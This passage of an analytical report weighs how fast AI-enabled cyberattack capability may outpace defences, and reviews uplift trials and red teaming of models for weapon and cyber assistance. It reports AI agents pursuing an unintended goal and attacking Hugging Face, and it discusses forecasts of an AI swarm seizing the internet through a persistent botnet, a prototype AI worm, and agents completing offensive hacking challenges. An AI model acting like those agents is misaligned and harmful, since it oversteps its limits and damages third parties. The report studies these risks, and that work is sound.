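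Three days after the NSA's call, Anthropic (2026) gave more detail in a joint statement with OpenAI. Each company had been testing models it had not released when its researchers discovered, independently of the other's, that part of the internet's cryptography is weaker than people had thought. The problem lies in the mathematics itself and leaves NIST's post-quantum standards untouched, and the companies see no immediate danger to the public. The companies did not publish their methods, but they brought forward the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

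Organisations with money and specialist staff can evidently shorten a defence lead time considerably when they have a reason to. The two companies would finish about eleven years after the 2016 call for designs. Federal agencies would complete the signatures on their most important systems about fifteen years after the call, and many small firms have not begun.

The statement also says that these weaknesses have always existed, so a server with every other protection of 2026 could still depend on weak mathematics. If somebody turned such a weakness into a practical attack, all the systems relying on the affected algorithm would become vulnerable at once, including those installed last week. At worst, based on Cloudflare's February figures, this would affect 40% of user connections and 90% of the origins it scans. The true share could be far smaller, as the companies have not named the algorithms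 or said how much an attack would cost.

Adopting stronger encryption late also leaves earlier data at risk, because adversaries can record encrypted data now and read it once they can break the encryption. A medical record sent in 2026 may still be sensitive in 2036. If the hospital changes its encryption in 2030, the change won't protect records that somebody captured before then.

The newest algorithms are also open to doubt. Separate research by Anthropic, published just before the NSA's call, had weakened the mathematical case for ML-KEM and for ML-DSA, one of the signature standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quotes the company as "somewhat less confident" in their long-run security, though Anthropic had found no practical way to break them. Cloudflare measures support for a hybrid method that combines ML-KEM with an older algorithm, so an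 attacker would have to defeat both. The NSA's guidance left the standards unchanged, and Otto takes the view that being able to replace an algorithm quickly now matters as much as its strength.

### The exposed share

Adoption curves allow us to work out how much is at risk at a given matched year. Let s_v be the share of systems whose defence vintage is year v. If the matched year is m, then

exposed share E(m) = sum of s_v over all v ≤ m.

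These are the systems that have not adopted the standard of year m + 1, so E(m) is also one minus the adoption of that standard. Patching and replacement lower the exposed share, and advances in AI increase it by raising m.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of the systems in use in 2026 meet only a pre-2010 standard, 15% meet one from 2010 to 2017, 30% meet one from 2018 to 2022, and 50% meet a newer one. The exposed share reaches 5% when the matched year passes 2009, 20% when it passes 2017, and 50% when it passes 2022. Harm can therefore begin long before the crossing date.

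The time until half of all systems are exposed depends on how fast the matched year advances and whether owners keep updating. For the earlier example of an AI system from the start of 2026 that matches 2010, the table gives the date when half would be exposed, first if nobody updates anything after 2026, and then if owners update just enough to keep the mix of ages the same.

| Advance of matched year | Half exposed, no updates | Half exposed, same mixture of ages | Crossing |
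|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 years per year | August 2027 | late 2027 | mid-2028 |
| 3.5 years per year | mid-2029 | late 2030 | 2032 |

Looking only at the crossing loses the most warning time when AI improves slowly. If the matched year advanced by only one year per calendar year, the crossing would never come, but about 5% of systems would always be exposed if the mixture of ages stayed constant.

The formula assumes that the assessor determined the matched year using systems that were fully up to date in each past year. A random sample of the servers in use in 2005 would include some that met only the standard of 1999. Such a sample is useful for judging what an attack in 2005 would have done, but a matched year based on it already reflects some of that period's neglect. Combining that matched year with today's mixture of vintages would count part of the neglect twice.

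The exposed share also depends on whether we count systems or organisations. If 5% of systems predate 2010 and an organisation has 20 systems drawn at random, the chance that it has at least one old system is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. The real figure would be lower because old systems tend to cluster in the same places, and getting into one old system often falls well short of disabling the organisation. Even so, the exposed share of organisations could be several times the exposed share of systems.

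### Who comes last, and what they control

Counting every system equally would be reasonable only if they all mattered equally. If c_v is the average harm from losing a system of vintage v, the exposed share of potential harm is

the sum of s_v × c_v over v ≤ m, divided by the same sum over all vintages.

The next table adds invented harm values to the earlier example, on the assumption that the oldest systems more often run hospitals and power stations.

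| Defence vintage | Share of systems | Exposed share so far | Harm per system | Exposed share of harm so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | 5% | 5% | 6 | 21% |
| 2010–2017 | 15% | 20% | 2 | 43% |
| 2018–2022 | 30% | 50% | 1 | 64% |
| 2023–2026 | 50% | 100% | 1 | 100% |

A matched year of 2009 would now put about a fifth of the potential harm within reach, rather than a twentieth. A simple count of machines could also exaggerate the danger, because most of the oldest ones may be computers that nobody relies on, and a single well-defended cloud company may matter more than thousands of small firms. Adding up harms one system at a time is also a simplification, because losing every hospital in one city is much worse than losing the same number in different cities.

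Important systems may often be among the last to receive defences. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK* that operators of critical infrastructure have to run continuously, get only short periods for testing, and depend on old equipment connected to newer networks. A utility cannot restart its control system whenever a patch appears, and a faulty patch could cause the outage it was meant to prevent. Healey expects industrial systems, medical devices and old hospital hardware to fall outside the protection that large AI companies and platforms may offer, as well as home routers, whose owners may never have updated one.

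Verizon found that small firms face many of the same threats as larger organisations, often with fewer resources, and that ransomware hits them disproportionately. Otto quotes an executive at the security company Keyfactor who expects the same shortage of money and staff to slow the post-quantum migration, especially in critical infrastructure. The firm doing the work also bears the whole cost, though customers and other firms on the same network share the benefit.

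A risk estimate should also consider who would want to attack the exposed systems, because attackers do not choose targets at random. In Verizon's data, 88% of all breaches had a financial motive, but 71% of 597 breaches at utilities involved espionage. An old control system that does not attract ordinary criminals may still interest a foreign state.

Some systems are already outdated when their owners install them. According to Matishak and Martin, the NSA warned that buying equipment without quantum-resistant protection could create lasting vulnerabilities and require expensive hardware replacement. New purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. A water company outside that rule could still buy a controller in 2027 that has only the older cryptography and cannot be upgraded. If the controller lasts twenty years, the company will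 still be using that cryptography in 2047.

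## Projecting the comparison into the future

An assessor can use the exposed share to identify which systems are in danger now. To predict when up-to-date systems will be in danger, the assessor must also assume that the matched year has been advancing at a measurable rate and will keep doing so. Without any measured matched years, the evidence for both assumptions comes indirectly from how fast AI is improving and how defenders react when attackers improve.

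### The pace of AI progress

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete unaided, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling about every eight months. At that pace, it would grow eightfold in two years.

Progress has probably sped up since then. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated in November that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up likely came from AI helping with the research. If cyber tasks have followed the same pattern, their length now doubles every four months and grows 64-fold in two years. Outsiders cannot check the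 estimate in detail because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

Doubling the pace of AI can cut the time to the crossing by much more than half. The gap closes at the matched year's rate of advance minus one, so doubling a slow advance raises the closing speed proportionally more than doubling a fast one. The table uses the 16-year era gap from the earlier invented example and assumes defences keep improving at the same rate.

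| Advance of matched year | Time to crossing | Advance after doubling | Time to crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 years per year | 2.5 years | 15 | 1.1 years |
| 1.5 | 32 years | 3 | 8 years |
| 1 | never | 2 | 16 years |

An acceleration like the one METR describes therefore matters most for dangers that seemed remote. An assessor who had relied on the old trend to rule out that a threshold would be crossed would have to reconsider.

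It is less clear that the matched year has sped up as much as the models have. METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a quick way to tell whether the model has reached it. Turning a known flaw into a working exploit is such a task, but staying hidden in thousands of networks for months is not, because success takes a long time to confirm and defenders keep changing the problem. The estimate is therefore better evidence about breaking in than about keeping control. The trend in task length also does not measure defences.

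### How defenders respond

The fifth premise is easier to dispute, because defenders work harder when threats grow, as Microsoft did after the worms of the early 2000s. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview to try to start this work before attackers had anything comparable.

The value of a head start depends on how long it lasts. When Halstead and Righetti asked about a four-month lead for vetted defenders, several respondents doubted that it would be enough, and some argued that releasing the model to everyone afterwards would cancel much of the benefit. Four months is longer than the median organisation takes to install a patch, but maintainers have to write the patch first, and they had finished very few patches for the Glasswing flaws when Anthropic announced the project.

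In the earlier example, current defences began 2026 with a lead of 48 units over AI, AI gained 12.5 units a year and defences gained 3. Suppose now that defenders respond to their shrinking lead by adding a fixed amount to their yearly progress for every unit of lead they have lost. All the numbers are again invented.

| Extra yearly progress per unit of lead lost | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Crossing in early 2031 |
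| 0.15 units, at once | Crossing in mid-2035 |
| 0.25 units, at once | No crossing; the lead settles at 10 units |
| 0.25 units, after a delay of four years | Crossing in spring 2031 |

A modest difference in how strongly defenders respond determines whether the crossing happens in 2035 or never. In the third case, AI and defences end up improving at the same rate, and a lead of 10 units then equals about ten months of progress. The era gap would shrink from 16 years to about ten months and stay there. An assessor watching it shrink might well wrongly announce that a crossing was imminent.

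The four-year delay removes nearly all the benefit of the response. Defenders in the last row respond as strongly as those in the third, but they postpone the crossing by only about two months compared with doing nothing extra. Large technology companies may be closer to the third row, since several brought their encryption deadlines forward within days of a warning. A hospital that can replace equipment only every ten years is closer to the last row, or worse off.

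### Better tools for both sides

Defenders can also use the attackers' tools. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that when both sides invest more in ground invasions and cyberattacks, the growing investment tends to favour the attacker at first and the defender later. They called this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. When few troops guard a long border, an invader can find a gap, and adding troops to both sides gives the invader more force to push through it. With enough troops, the defender can cover the whole border.

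A small calculation shows how this could work for software. Suppose a program has ten flaws, attackers and defenders search for them independently, and each side finds any given flaw with probability p. Defenders repair a share r of the flaws they find before an attack comes. The attack succeeds if attackers have found at least one flaw that is still open, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − p(1 − rp))¹⁰.

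| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attack succeeds if r = 100% | Attack succeeds if r = 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% | 62% |
| 50% | 94% | 98% |
| 90% | 61% | 98% |
| 99% | 9% | 97% |

With prompt repair, better search tools first make the program much more dangerous to rely on and then make it safe again. If three in ten repairs come too late, the program never becomes safe again. Even if 95% come in time, an attack would succeed about 46% of the time when both sides find almost every flaw. These figures overstate the attacker's chances against a well-run network, where an attacker who gets through one flaw usually meets another layer of defence. But they show why the optimistic half of the argument depends on repair, which is slower than discovery and which AI has so far accelerated less. The outages of November 2026, apparently caused by hurried patching,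 suggest that rushing repairs creates problems of its own.

Defenders face a similar problem once an attacker is inside. Marcus Hutchins, who writes as MalwareTech, cites a figure from the security company CrowdStrike that attackers in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to move from their first foothold to another machine or to higher privileges. An organisation that takes 30 minutes to shut an intruder out would be a minute too late to stop the average attacker, even if an AI system raised the alarm instantly. Hutchins also thinks that defensive AI has the harder job, because it has to identify which alarms are real and where the intruder has gone without cutting off a service that the business needs, while an attacking system only has to check whether each step worked.

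Hutchins does not conclude that attackers will win. He recommends defences that work without anyone having to react, such as storing passwords where an intruder cannot reach them and using software that automatically isolates a machine when it detects credential theft. Both already exist and neither requires generative AI. If he is right, defenders could improve a great deal by adopting defences that are a few years old, but their progress again depends on how quickly they adopt them.

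### The long record of balance

Another reason to doubt the projection is that earlier technological revolutions did not let attackers prevail. The cost of computing has fallen by about seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s. A forecaster then who learned that lone criminals would one day carry enormous computing power in their pockets might have expected disaster, but cyberattacks have remained a costly nuisance without overwhelming defenses. Deaths in war have mostly swung between about 1 and 100 per 100,000 people a year since 1400, with almost no long-run trend, although armies went from swords to tanks and aircraft. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without any noticeable rise in biological attacks.

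One possible explanation is that attackers have to defend themselves too. An invading army must hold the territory it takes, and a criminal gang needs good security to keep out the police and its rivals. A tool that makes attack easier would therefore help its users less than it first appears.

However, these records are a poor measure of the balance between attack and defence. People put valuable things online only if they can protect them reasonably well, so the share of online wealth lost to attackers could stay flat even if the balance moved a long way. For example, codebreakers in the Second World War often managed to read enemy messages, but ordinary people can now download encryption so strong that even a government would normally look for a way around it. Much of online commerce depends on this huge shift towards defence, yet it would hardly appear in a graph of loss rates. Deaths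 in war are also a bad guide, since the trenches of the First World War strongly favoured defenders and casualties were still enormous. Security's share of all computing spending would probably be more informative.

A stable average can also hide dangerous swings. If deaths range from 1 to 100 per 100,000, the return to normal does not help those who lived during the peak. Individual hackers had the advantage for several years between 1998 and 2005 before security caught up. A capability threshold is supposed to give warning of such periods.

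The strongest reply is that defenders who keep up with slow attackers may not keep up with fast ones. The slow defenders in the last row of the earlier table respond after four years. If attackers gained 4 units a year rather than 12.5, these defenders would start with a lead of 48 and never let it fall below 42, and they could keep that up for decades. If the attackers' pace then jumped to 12.5, the crossing would come in less than six years. The long record would not have distinguished these defenders from ones who respond at once, because the difference only matters when attackers improve quickly. History is therefore decent evidence that defenders catch up if they have years to do it, but much weaker evidence about whether they can catch up in months.

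### Amodei's forecast

The best-known recent forecast of a crossing is Amodei's (2026) *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for AI companies to slow down. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be "capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers under one controller. He gave the warning on 12 September 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

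Amodei reasons that the agents in that incident worked together towards a goal nobody intended but lacked the ability to do catastrophic damage, and that because AI is improving at an accelerating rate, a later swarm with the same faults could have that ability. This extends a trend from one case. In making this forecast, Amodei names no past year whose defences the agents would have overwhelmed, and doesn't estimate how strong current defences are or how fast they are improving. Sabin reports that the prediction appeared to extrapolate from outside evaluations of the agents. The forecast therefore relies on something like the fifth premise without the first three.

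If the crossing is between six months and a year away, the era gap in years must be between half the closing speed and the full closing speed. At the closing speed of 6.5 from the earlier example, leading systems in September 2026 would have had to match the defences of some year between early 2020 and mid-2023. At a closing speed of 2.5, they would have had to match those of 2024 or 2025. Matching a year's defences here means taking lasting control of a very large share of all connected machines, and nobody has shown that any AI system could do this against the defences of 2020. The forecast could still be right, but its argument lacks this comparison, so readers can't tell from it how far the swarm had left to go.

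The damage figure also changed as the warning spread. Amodei wrote of potentially "hundreds of billions of dollars", and Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, gave the same figure. Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, gave it as billions. Damage in the billions would not be new, since NotPetya did that much without any help from AI. Hundreds of billions would exceed the worst case that Halstead and Righetti consider plausible for either of the 2017 worms. They estimate that WannaCry could have cost on the order of $100 billion without the accidental kill switch that stopped it after seven hours, as could NotPetya without the features that concentrated it on Ukraine.

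Amodei's forecast concerns what a swarm could do if safeguards were poor, rather than what one will do, and he gave no probability for it. He made it while arguing for a slowdown, which would make the forecast harder to test if it happened. The leaders of OpenAI and SpaceXAI endorsed his call, while the investor Chamath Palihapitiya saw it as a case for concentrating power in Anthropic. Berkowitz notes that Anthropic buys data-centre capacity from Elon Musk, the head of SpaceXAI. These interests are a reason to ask all sides for evidence, but they do not affect what a swarm can do.

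### The critics

Ciaran Martin, the former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called the forecast "not a credible warning". According to Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, Martin objected that Amodei had not explained how the swarm would break into so many systems, how the botnet would persist or how it would escape law enforcement. These are fair questions, and any definition of overwhelming the internet would have to cover all of them. They show that Amodei had not made his case, but they do not show that a swarm could not overwhelm the internet.

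Other critics gave reasons to think it could not. Matt Tait, who used to work for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, argued that Anthropic's most capable models run only on machines that "are functionally supercomputers", so they could not copy themselves across the ordinary internet. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Sabin that hijacked devices cost an ordinary botnet almost nothing, whereas a swarm of AI agents needs a model and the computing power to run it. The owner of a commercial model can watch for abuse and cut off access, and an attacker who uses an open model still has to pay for the computing.

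The cost objection is strong against a botnet in which every captured machine runs a leading AI model. It is weaker if AI agents in a data centre find the flaws and write the attack, and ordinary malware spreads it. MalwareTech observes that language models are very slow compared with conventional code, and that WannaCry could infect hundreds of systems in the time a chatbot takes to answer a greeting. An attacker would therefore have good reason to use AI only for the preparation. Smaller models may also be able to do some of the work that critics think requires large ones. University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* describes a prototype worm, built with open-weight models, that adapts its attack to each target before copying itself. The researchers ran it in a closed simulation of a few dozen connected devices, so the result is evidence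 that such a worm is possible, but very weak evidence about whether it could survive on the real internet.

Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify considers a complete takeover nearly impossible because the internet is made up of so many different networks and technologies. That variety protects against any single flaw, but organisations share many of the same suppliers. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. Ortutay recalls that one faulty update from a security firm in 2024 grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks around the world. That example supports Madduluri's point about disruption but not the idea of lasting control, because the firm was trying to end the problem.

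Marcus Hutchins, who writes as MalwareTech, had made the broadest case for continuity earlier in September, before the essay appeared. Attackers automated their work long before generative AI, and the time they need to spread inside a network was already falling steadily when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Hutchins saw little sign that most criminals were using AI for the parts of an attack that people still do by hand. In his view, they were succeeding without it and could buy better services from other criminals. He was also unimpressed by Mythos Preview's results on AISI's simulated network, because he estimated that each success cost between $8,000 and $42,000, enough to hire several human attackers. He acknowledges that AISI saw performance still climbing at the largest budget it tried. The price of running a given level of AI also tends to fall, so his comparison fits spring 2026 better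 than 2027.

The number of sceptics is slightly misleading, because two of them work for the same security company, Expel, and their opinions may not be independent. Greg Notch, who told Sabin that a malicious swarm was "far-fetched", is its chief technology officer, and *AI malware* (Scholes, 2026) names Hutchins as its principal threat researcher. The developers' opinions are not independent either. The sceptics' record on timing is also imperfect, since Mythos Preview arrived earlier than most of Halstead and Righetti's respondents had expected.

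### The record of autumn 2026

Some early evidence has appeared since the essay. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but otherwise not novel, and it judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

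Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate rose nearly eightfold, from fewer than 7 to about 52. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. These figures suggest a sharp increase in breaches, but the number of reports is a rough measure because a single break-in at a shared supplier can produce reports from many of its customers, and organisations may report more readily when breaches are in the news. Sixteen days is also a short period for inferring a trend.

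On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). The warning shows that attackers are trying, but not how often they have succeeded or how much damage they have done.

This record is hard to reconcile with Hutchins's view that criminals had little interest in AI, at least for the months after he wrote. It fits his other main claim fairly well, since the NCSC also found that ordinary good practice still works. It is also close to what one would expect if attackers had become able to reach more of the systems with old defence vintages while up-to-date systems mostly withstood attack.

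As evidence about an internet takeover, the record is weak, because a rise in familiar attacks was likely whether or not Amodei was right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader gave the forecast a 10% chance in September, and thought an autumn like this one 90% likely if the forecast was correct and 60% likely if it was not. The reader should now give it

0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 14%.

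The absence of a takeover so far is even weaker evidence. Only 12 weeks had passed by 5 December 2026, and the forecast window runs from 12 March to 12 September 2027.

An AI-built botnet that survived a coordinated attempt to remove it before the window closes would be strong evidence for Amodei's forecast, especially if many of the captured machines were fully patched. So would a replay test in which agents kept control of a monitored network for weeks while skilled defenders tried to evict them. If the leading models of spring 2027 repeatedly failed such tests with generous budgets, that would count heavily against the forecast. A summer without an attack would not settle the question, since developers might have contained a swarm that was capable of one, or nobody might have built such a swarm.

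## Comparison with uplift studies and red teaming

Amodei and his critics were arguing about what AI agents could do on their own. Developers more often judge a model's danger by what people can do with it. Their main methods are uplift trials and expert red teaming, in which specialists probe the model and judge how much help it gives. Unlike retrospective counterfactuals, neither method involves a past year.

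### How an uplift trial works

In an uplift study, researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they are worried about, then randomly assign them to work either with an AI model or with only baseline tools, usually the internet without AI. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in skill and motivation, so if one group does clearly better, the model is the likely reason. Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so participants attempt a proxy, such as a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills or a written plan that nobody will carry out. Graders score the work without knowing which group it came from. The researchers then report an effect size and an uncertainty range. If 20% of the control group and 30% of the AI group succeed, the effect is 10 percentage points, or a risk ratio of 1.5.

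Uplift studies can mismeasure how much AI helps people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which proposes 33 guidelines for such trials, warns that AI can raise scores by making answers longer or more fluent without making anyone more capable. Control participants may also use AI secretly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard, adds that search engines now include AI-generated answers, which control participants may see. If a fifth of the control group gets the full benefit of AI, the measured effect shrinks by a fifth.

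Organizations use the word "uplift" differently. According to the *Principles and Guidelines*, RAND uses it for any improvement in human performance from AI, while OpenAI rarely uses the term and has used it for the improvement of one model version over another. Two uplift figures may therefore measure different things.

### Expert red teaming

In April 2026, Anthropic asked over a dozen specialists to work through weapon scenarios with Claude Mythos Preview and rate its help from 0 to 4. A 0 meant the model offered nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, and a 4 meant it offered rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The median score was 2, which meant the model saved an expert meaningful time. The highest score was 3, from two biologists.

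There was no control group, so each expert compared the model with their own idea of what a web search or a colleague would have provided. Several found the model most helpful on topics they knew little about. One cautioned that this might partly be because people struggle to recognise errors outside their own field, in which case the ratings are too high. The ratings can also vary widely. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 in September, two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and a third gave it 0.

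Red teaming is better suited to discovering that a dangerous ability exists, because one convincing example is enough and experts can follow up whatever looks alarming. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, accept this, but argue that it cannot by itself show whether a model helps non-experts in general. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

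### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

The early trials found little uplift. In a study that RAND published in 2024, 15 teams planned biological attacks, some using only the internet and others also using a language model from the summer of 2023. Gupta and colleagues report that the viability of the plans did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.64). OpenAI's 2024 trial had 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, and gave some of each group access to GPT-4. The model raised accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models were so much weaker than current ones.

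By 2025 the effects on written plans were larger. *Human uplift trials* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to plan the acquisition of a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Gupta and colleagues cite scores 2.53 times as high as the control group's with Claude Opus 4, and 1.70 times as high with the smaller Sonnet 4. With so few people, one or two unusually able participants could have changed these ratios substantially.

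Two larger studies used models of the same generation, including Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and reached very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. Assignment was not fully random, because ten participants alternated between the two conditions in a fixed pattern.

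Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices with hands-on laboratory work. Their organisation, Active Site, gave 153 novices access to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The five tasks modelled the skills needed to build a virus, and the scorers did not know who had used AI. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The confidence interval for the risk ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

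The study found some signs that AI helped. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the control group (p = 0.059). When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

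The two studies measured different outcomes, accuracy in one and completed work in the other, so 4.16 and 1.4 are not strictly comparable. But since the models were similar, most of the gap probably comes from the choice of proxy. Novices in the laboratory often could not tell when a model was wrong, and both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Results from AISI also suggest AI helps most with planning. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), also tested practical work by people without laboratory experience, but it was too small to support firm conclusions.

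Even the Active Site trial, with 77 people per group, was too small to answer its main question. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. At a base rate of 6.6%, a standard calculation gives about 320 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. The number rises to about 540 with the significance threshold of 0.005, instead of 0.05, that the *Principles and Guidelines* recommend for new causal claims.

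### The trials of 2026

In its April trial of Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave biologists with PhDs, but no background in weapons, 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, each of which would make the procedure fail.

| Group | People | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
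| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |

The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than six people with only the internet, but nobody produced a complete protocol. The average number of failures was also well above the level Anthropic would have considered notable, which was fewer than 1.8. People using Opus 4.6 appear to have done worse than those using its predecessor, perhaps because they had to fit their 16 hours into three days rather than four. If so, a small difference in conditions can affect results as much as a new generation of model.

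The average result improved from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, but the best protocol written with each model had two critical failures. The best result may matter more for judging risk, since a single capable attacker could be enough. The Effective Altruism Forum post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* makes a related criticism of the Active Site trial, arguing that uplift to experts matters more than uplift to novices and will come first.

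In June, Anthropic reported on its next model, Mythos 5. Seven chemists with PhDs who had the model significantly outperformed three who had only the internet. In a separate exercise, six biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using AI, designed a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease beat all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, and the teams did it in 16 hours. When Anthropic repeated the exercise in September with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the teams with specialists did slightly better, but the change in ranking could easily be chance. No team in either exercise worked without AI, so the time saved is only an estimate.

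Gupta and colleagues, most of whom work or worked at Amazon, published the most carefully specified of these designs in July. They tested unreleased models with three groups of non-experts. One group planned an attack without AI and then revised the plan with it, another planned only without AI, and the third had AI from the start. This design separates help in creating a plan from help in improving one. In every domain, some model-assisted plans earned expert-level ratings for their instructions, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. Without the comparison with the control group, the ratings would have made the models look much more dangerous.

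No laboratory trial as large as Active Site's appears to have tested a 2026 model. Participants in Active Site's trial mostly used models from the Opus 4 generation, and Anthropic has since released Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and the Mythos models. Anthropic finds it hard to say with confidence whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and applies safeguards as though the model could. The 2025 result is therefore decent evidence about the chatbots available that summer, but it only weakly indicates what a novice could do now.

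### A cyber trial and what happened next

The best example of how quickly a trial can go out of date comes from cybersecurity. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that AISI commissioned RAND to run between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants had eight hours to attempt three simulated attacks from beginning to end. Half of them had AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

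The differences were mostly not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. The models' safeguards hindered participants with AI, half of whom met refusals. The trial therefore measured the products as sold, whereas Active Site had arranged for models without safety classifiers.

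RAND published these results on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that they had given the same challenges to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, an agent that can run commands itself. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The person supervising it needed no meaningful knowledge of cybersecurity and had to step in only when a process hung.

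Both results can be true, because people using 2025 chatbots had to understand the advice, type the commands and work out what had gone wrong, and most of them could not. The agents of April 2026 did all of that themselves. A trial of how well people work with a chatbot is therefore a poor guide to a system that needs little human help.

Comparisons without random assignment are harder to interpret. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) covers a three-day hacking contest in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams seemed to gain most from AI, the opposite of the pattern in RAND's trial. But the article does not mention random assignment. If teams chose whether to use AI agents, the skilled teams that did may already have been unusually good.

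### Marginal risk

An uplift trial shows how much better people do with AI, but not how much harm follows. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that what matters is marginal risk, measured against what people could already do with existing tools and given existing defences. They were writing about open-weight models, but the argument applies to any model. An analyst should:

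1. identify the threat and who would carry it out;
2. estimate the risk that exists without the model;
3. describe the defences that already exist;
4. look for evidence that the model adds to the risk;
5. ask how easily defenders could respond to the addition;
6. state the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six of them incomplete. The fact that a model provides information about dangerous pathogens, for example, is a weak argument against it if the same information is on Wikipedia. The group judged that open image models already added considerably to the risk of fake sexual images of real people, but that the marginal risk was low for automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers had used automated tools for years and defenders could use the new ones too.

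That judgement assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Mythos Preview makes the second assumption much more doubtful than it was in 2024, although Anthropic tried to preserve the first by giving selected defenders early access. Kapoor and colleagues expected marginal risk to change as models and defences change, so old estimates need revisiting.

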